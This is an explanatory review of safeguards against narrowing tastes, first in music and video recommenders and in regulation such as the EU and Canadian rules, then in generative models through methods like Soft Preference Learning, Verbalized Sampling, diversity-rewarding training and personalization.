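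But measuring retention takes a long time and many subscribers. If 2% of subscribers leave each month, a service needs roughly 300,000 people in each group of an experiment to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 1.9%. Retention is also an indirect safeguard, since nobody has shown that making people's listening more varied keeps them subscribed, and satisfied subscribers can still have narrow habits.

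### User controls and legal rules

Users can also influence recommendations themselves, as they did with the slider in Liang and Willemsen's study. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer users at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. The rule applies to services the European Commission has designated, including YouTube and TikTok. It doesn't cover Netflix's own catalogue, because the Act defines online platforms as services that publish material supplied by their users. Spotify is harder to classify because it hosts podcasts and users' playlists alongside licensed music.

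This option gives people more control over how their data is used, but it may not make what they consume more varied. A service could comply by listing its most popular items, and in Spotify's podcast experiment a similar list led to more concentrated listening than personalized picks did.

The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, as revised in 2018, requires on-demand video services to reserve at least 30% of their catalogues for European works and to give those works prominence. There are exemptions for small services, and the quota doesn't apply to music. Because the quota applies to the catalogue, a service can meet it even if viewers watch few of the European titles.

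Canada's Online Streaming Act, which became law in 2023, covers music and video. It lets the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, set conditions on how services present Canadian programmes and help people discover them, but the CRTC can't require a particular algorithm. Quebec's government went further in May 2025 with Bill 109, which provides for regulations on how much French-language content digital services offer and how easily people can find it.

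Rules of this kind directly change which works are available or visible, but they change consumption only if people choose those works. They could also keep Quebec's charts different from those elsewhere while giving its listeners more songs in common.

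## Safeguards for preference-tuned generative models

Safeguards for recommenders change which existing items people see, while safeguards for generative models change how developers train a model or what people ask it for. Almost all tests of the latter so far measure only the models' outputs, so, like offline tests of recommenders, they don't show what people would choose.

### Outputs in proportion to raters' preferences

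The closest counterpart to calibration is Soft Preference Learning, a training method that Slocum and colleagues designed to keep outputs in proportion to raters' divided preferences. In standard preference tuning, the penalty $\beta$ does two jobs. It keeps the model close to its starting point, and it preserves variety. Soft Preference Learning gives each job its own setting and maximizes

$$\text{average reward} + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_0)$$

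Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the model's outputs, which rises with their variety. The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_0)$ rises when the model produces things that the starting model would rarely have produced. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, this is standard tuning. When a share $p$ of raters prefer A to B, the tuned model's odds are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

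Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, but the starting model produces it only 10% of the time.

| Training | How often the tuned model produces A |
|---|---|
| Standard, $\beta = 0.1$ | 87% |
| Standard, $\beta = 1$ | 14% |
| Soft Preference Learning, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ | 55% |

A stronger standard penalty keeps the majority's choice from dominating the model's output, but it also keeps the model closer to its behavior before preference tuning. Controlling these two effects separately brings the share of outputs that match the majority's choice close to the 60% of raters who prefer it.

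Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on Mistral-7B, a small open model, by generating 16 responses to each of 500 requests. They compared it with raising the temperature, which makes each word choice more random and is the usual way to get more variety from a finished model. In stories about a doctor and a relative, the standard model repeatedly named the doctor Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, one story became gibberish, while Soft Preference Learning varied the names and relationships in readable prose. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than temperature alone on all nine pairings of a variety measure with a quality measure, and it beat every other sampling method tested on six of them.

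With Soft Preference Learning, quality still fell as variety increased. The method worked best somewhere between standard tuning and exact proportionality, so a developer who wanted outputs to match raters' preferences exactly would have to accept lower quality. On maths problems, standard tuning did best on easy and medium questions. Soft Preference Learning helped on hard questions when the model had many attempts, because the model tried more approaches.

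Even exact proportionality would be a looser safeguard than calibration in a recommender, because it matches the raters' mix and not each user's own.

### Training on the people a model should resemble

Developers can also train a model to imitate examples from the population whose variety they want it to match. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests this on four small open models, using three large surveys of social and political attitudes. Each prompt asked the model to pick an answer as a member of a specified demographic group. The researchers divided the chance that two of the model's answers would match by the chance that two real members' answers would. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much.

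Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. With more than about 3,000 fine-tuning examples, all four models' ratios stayed within 10% of 1 on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could do harm; on one survey, the fourth model's ratio rose to 2.2 before it came back down.

Chance explains part of this narrowing. If people split evenly between two answers, two people picked at random will agree half the time. A model trained on a small sample of them might learn a 60/40 or a 40/60 split, and in either case two of its answers would match 52% of the time. Errors in opposite directions both make the model narrower, so they don't cancel out.

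A model's output can also be too varied before fine-tuning. When the researchers compared the structure of computer programs, two of the four models wrote programs that varied more than people's did, with ratios as low as 0.74. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four models closer to the human level, increasing variation in some and reducing it in others.

The researchers also prove that a model whose probabilities closely match people's answers must have about the right amount of variety. But a model can have the right amount of variety without matching people's answers. If 70% of people say yes and the model says no 70% of the time, the ratio of its variety to theirs is exactly 1.

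Olmo 3 lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, but its Think version was trained on examples written by other language models, whereas people wrote these examples. Matching people's range would be harder in fiction or music than in a survey, where each question has only a handful of possible answers.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes an attempt to make generated fiction more varied. The researchers first trained a model on a varied collection of creative writing, then used reinforcement learning to encourage more variety. The first stage weakened the model's ability to follow instructions, so they had to decide how much of the change to keep to restore that ability without losing the added variety.

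### Asking for several answers at once

Re-ranking gives a user a varied list, and people can get something similar from a generative model by asking for several answers at once. Zhang and colleagues, who described raters' bias towards typical text, propose a version called Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks for five responses with their probabilities. They explain that a model asked five separate times for a joke about coffee may repeat the most typical one, while the most typical set of five jokes contains different jokes.

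They tested the idea on models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, collecting 30 responses to each request. The table shows the responses' average variety, measured using embeddings on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

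People who compared pairs of responses also rated those from Verbalized Sampling as the most varied. But asking for a list accounts for most of the gain, about 60% for stories and almost 90% for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that Verbalized Sampling did about the same as a plain request for a list, or worse. In one test on simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid answers with a plain list of up to 100 and 87% when it also had to give probabilities. Llama 8B did slightly better with probabilities.

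The stated probabilities aren't reliable as numbers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites research in which a model's confidence in its alternative answers often added up to more than 1. They can still be useful for adjusting variety, since Zhang and colleagues got more varied responses by asking for ones with lower probabilities. A low number may work simply as a request for something unusual.

When models were asked for five responses at once, another language model judged the responses to be lower in quality, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Larger models gave better responses when they reasoned before answering or produced their lists over several turns.

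A model can give much more varied answers when asked for a range than when asked repeatedly for a single answer. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for a travel destination produced only two different places. One request for a distribution of destinations produced 35, with an entropy equivalent to about 16 equally likely destinations. The model could evidently name many places that it almost never offered by default.

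As with re-ranked playlists, giving each user a varied list doesn't guarantee that different users will choose different items. Suppose everyone gets the same five jokes and picks one. If they pick at random, two people will choose the same joke 20% of the time. If 60% pick the most familiar joke and the rest divide evenly among the other four, two people will match 40% of the time. Raters' preference for typical text suggests that users might well favor the familiar joke.

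### Training that rewards difference

Training can change what users get by default, without requiring them to know to ask for a list. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes Darling, a reinforcement learning method that rewards responses for differing in meaning as well as for quality.

In a simple version of this idea, a response's reward is its quality multiplied by the share of the other responses that differ from it. Suppose a model produces five jokes. Four are the same joke, with a quality of 0.9, and the fifth is different, with a quality of 0.8. Each copy of the repeated joke differs from only one of the other four responses, so it gets a reward of $0.9 \times 0.25$, or about 0.23. The fifth joke differs from all four, so it gets a reward of 0.8, and training makes it more likely.

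On five benchmarks of creative writing and instruction following, models trained with Darling gave better and more novel responses than models trained for quality alone. They also did better at competition maths. The researchers attribute the gains in quality to exploration. A model that tries more kinds of response during training has more chances to find a good one, much as a recommender can identify a good song by playing it to a few people. If the training compares separate responses to the same request, it should also help different users get different responses, which a recommender may not achieve by giving each user a varied list.

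Other training methods have had similar results. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) reports more varied stories in most of the model families it tested, generally with little loss of quality, though its quality scores came from automatic measures, not readers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to respond differently to each of several markers. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some of a tuned model's layers (the successive stages of its calculations) to their state before post-training. This produced a wider range of correct answers to open-ended questions, including when the researchers combined it with Verbalized Sampling.

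### When variety is a mistake

A generative model can give wrong answers, which is rarely a concern for a recommender. It should give everyone the same answer when asked for the largest Spanish-speaking country, but its answers can reasonably vary when it is asked to name any Spanish-speaking country. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests into eight types and specifies what should vary in each. A maths problem can have several methods but only one solution, while stories can differ in plot, setting and tone.

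One proposed remedy is to instruct the model to identify the type of request and then vary its responses in a way that suits it. When a question had one correct answer, general instructions to be diverse produced about two different answers in every five responses, so at least one was wrong. With the task-dependent instructions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet consistently gave a single answer. On creative requests, the task-dependent instructions produced more variety than the general ones.

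To check whether the types match what people notice, the researchers asked 22 people to judge whether 105 pairs of responses were meaningfully different. Half of the people used the definitions for each type, and half used their own sense of what counted as different. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90. This result is reassuring, although the study was small and left out maths problems.

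Jain and colleagues also question whether more varied responses have to be worse. A reward model scored the more varied responses lower, but when language models graded responses against a checklist for each request, GPT-4o's scores barely fell. If reward models learn raters' preference for typical text, they would give unusual responses lower scores even when those were just as good. However, the checklists may be too lenient, and the drop was more noticeable for open models. Those models identified the type of request correctly only about half the time, compared with 85% for commercial models, so their prompts more often called for the wrong kind of variety.

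### More varied raters, and more varied choices for them

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) show in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that recruiting a wider group of raters isn't enough to stop a small group's preferences from setting the default if the raters have only similar responses to choose from. For example, someone who would like a sad ending can't express that preference by choosing between four happy ones.

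The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, such as travel advice, people chose between responses that reflected different values, for example religious tradition or secular reasoning. The researchers also scored the responses of 21 language models on the same scales. In English, the models' scores were almost entirely within a secular and individualist range that covered only 41% of people's scores. Some of the variation among people may be due to chance, since each person's score on a scale is based on only about seven choices.

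When a model generated four responses independently, only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. When the researchers asked it for four responses representing diverse values, 60% of the sets did. They then used each kind of set to train models towards a particular value. Models trained on the deliberately varied responses beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time, while those trained on the independent responses won about as often as chance would predict. Varied responses from one model also worked better than ordinary responses from 21 models.

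This is arguably closer to a recommender's exploration than Verbalized Sampling is, because it is meant to find out what people like. The team used it to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people rated the responses to each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see where raters disagree instead of treating one person's choice as everyone's.

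Better data doesn't by itself make outputs more varied. The experiments trained each model towards one value at a time, so they tested whether a model can learn a preference but not whether it can reflect several. If a developer pools Community Alignment into a single reward model and tunes with a weak penalty, the model will still produce mostly what a modest majority of the new raters prefer. Its default output might then represent more people than before but vary just as little.

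### Asking users what they want

Recommender controls let people adjust what they get, and a generative model can also ask about preferences the user hasn't mentioned. In the model by Park and colleagues, asking nothing can be best on average when one group makes up 90% of users, but a question helps more when the audience divides evenly. Suppose two groups are equally large, an output has ten features and people differ from their group's preference on 10% of them. Without a question, the AI gets an average of five features wrong. One question usually reveals the user's group and cuts the average to 1.6. Questions are therefore a better safeguard for evenly divided tastes than for small minorities, unless developers give minority users extra weight.

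Giving people more control over a recommender doesn't necessarily lead them to seek variety. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some readers could see the interests a news recommender had inferred and adjust its choices. Readers moved towards less politically varied news whether or not they had these controls. The clearest difference was among readers who began with moderately varied news, as those with the controls narrowed less.

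### Learning each person's preferences

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that developers should stop tuning models for an average user who may not exist. Such a model poorly matches someone who is in the minority on several questions, such as whether answers should be direct or carefully qualified, on all of those questions. A developer could instead store a small set of adjustments for each user, or give the model a summary of the user's past choices. Gârbacea cites a benchmark on which personalized models did 15% to 30% better than others.

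The main objection to personalization is that it may narrow each person's range while making people's tastes less alike, as seemed to happen with Spotify's personalized podcast recommendations. Gârbacea takes this seriously and adds that a language model also analyzes and summarizes information, so it could narrow what people encounter more than a recommender does. It might also keep tastes from changing, because people's preferences develop partly through things they wouldn't have chosen, and a model that always satisfies current preferences removes those encounters.

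The mathematics of preference tuning supports part of this worry. Suppose a listener prefers rock to jazz in 60% of comparisons. If a developer builds a reward model for that listener alone and tunes with $\beta$ at 0.1 from equal starting odds, the generator will produce rock 98% of the time. The narrowing then occurs within each listener's output instead of across the audience. Combining personalization with Soft Preference Learning could keep the listener's own mix, which would be much closer to calibration in a recommender, but neither paper tests the combination.

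Gârbacea first replies that pooled models narrow people's views too, citing research in which heavy use of a language model led to almost 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. Gârbacea then proposes "bounded personalization", in which a model adapts its style and level of detail to the user but keeps the same standards of accuracy and safety for everyone. The model would also have to show users a minimum range of views. Many people say they don't want to live in a filter bubble, and a model could learn that preference too.

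These bounds suit political information better than culture. Gârbacea classes style and tone as clearly appropriate to personalize, and much of artistic taste would fall into that category. Protection against narrow taste would then depend on the minimum range, which is still a proposal. Growing apart is also a different problem in culture, where critics of streaming fear the opposite, that people's tastes will become more alike. It matters mainly to the extent that people value having songs and stories in common.

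The models people use can diverge even without personalization. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) examines what happens when people with different politics use different models and each model learns from its own users. A similar split could arise if fans of different genres preferred different music generators.

Few studies test whether people prefer a model tuned to them. In the *PRISM-X* (2026) experiment, 530 people compared an ordinary model with one tuned on pooled preferences, one tuned to their own and one given instructions about their preferences. This design can separate the appeal of personalization from that of preference tuning in general. But the sessions lasted 52 minutes on average, so they can't show whether anyone's tastes would narrow over months of use.

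### Recommender safeguards without a counterpart

No one appears to have published a long-term holdback test of users' taste for generative models. A developer could randomly assign some users to a less sharply tuned model for a year or more, then ask both groups to choose or create something without AI. In the closest study so far, researchers gave students ChatGPT for five days and tested their ideas up to a month later. Outside exposure to AI would be hard to control in a longer test, because people use several companies' models and see work that others have generated.

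Collective diversity is also harder to monitor in generative models than on streaming services. A streaming service can count how often people play each song, but two generated stories are rarely identical, so a developer has to decide which ones count as the same. The dispute over metaphors for time shows that measured diversity can depend heavily on that decision.

Recommenders can correct for their own influence if they record how likely they were to show each song. A developer can calculate how likely its model was to produce a given text, but the published text doesn't include that probability. Another company that trains on the text can't make the correction, and may not know that a model wrote it.

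Rules on local content don't transfer easily to generative models. The EU's quota for European works depends on a catalogue that regulators can inspect. A generative model has no catalogue, so a similar rule would have to apply to its training data or to a sample of its outputs.
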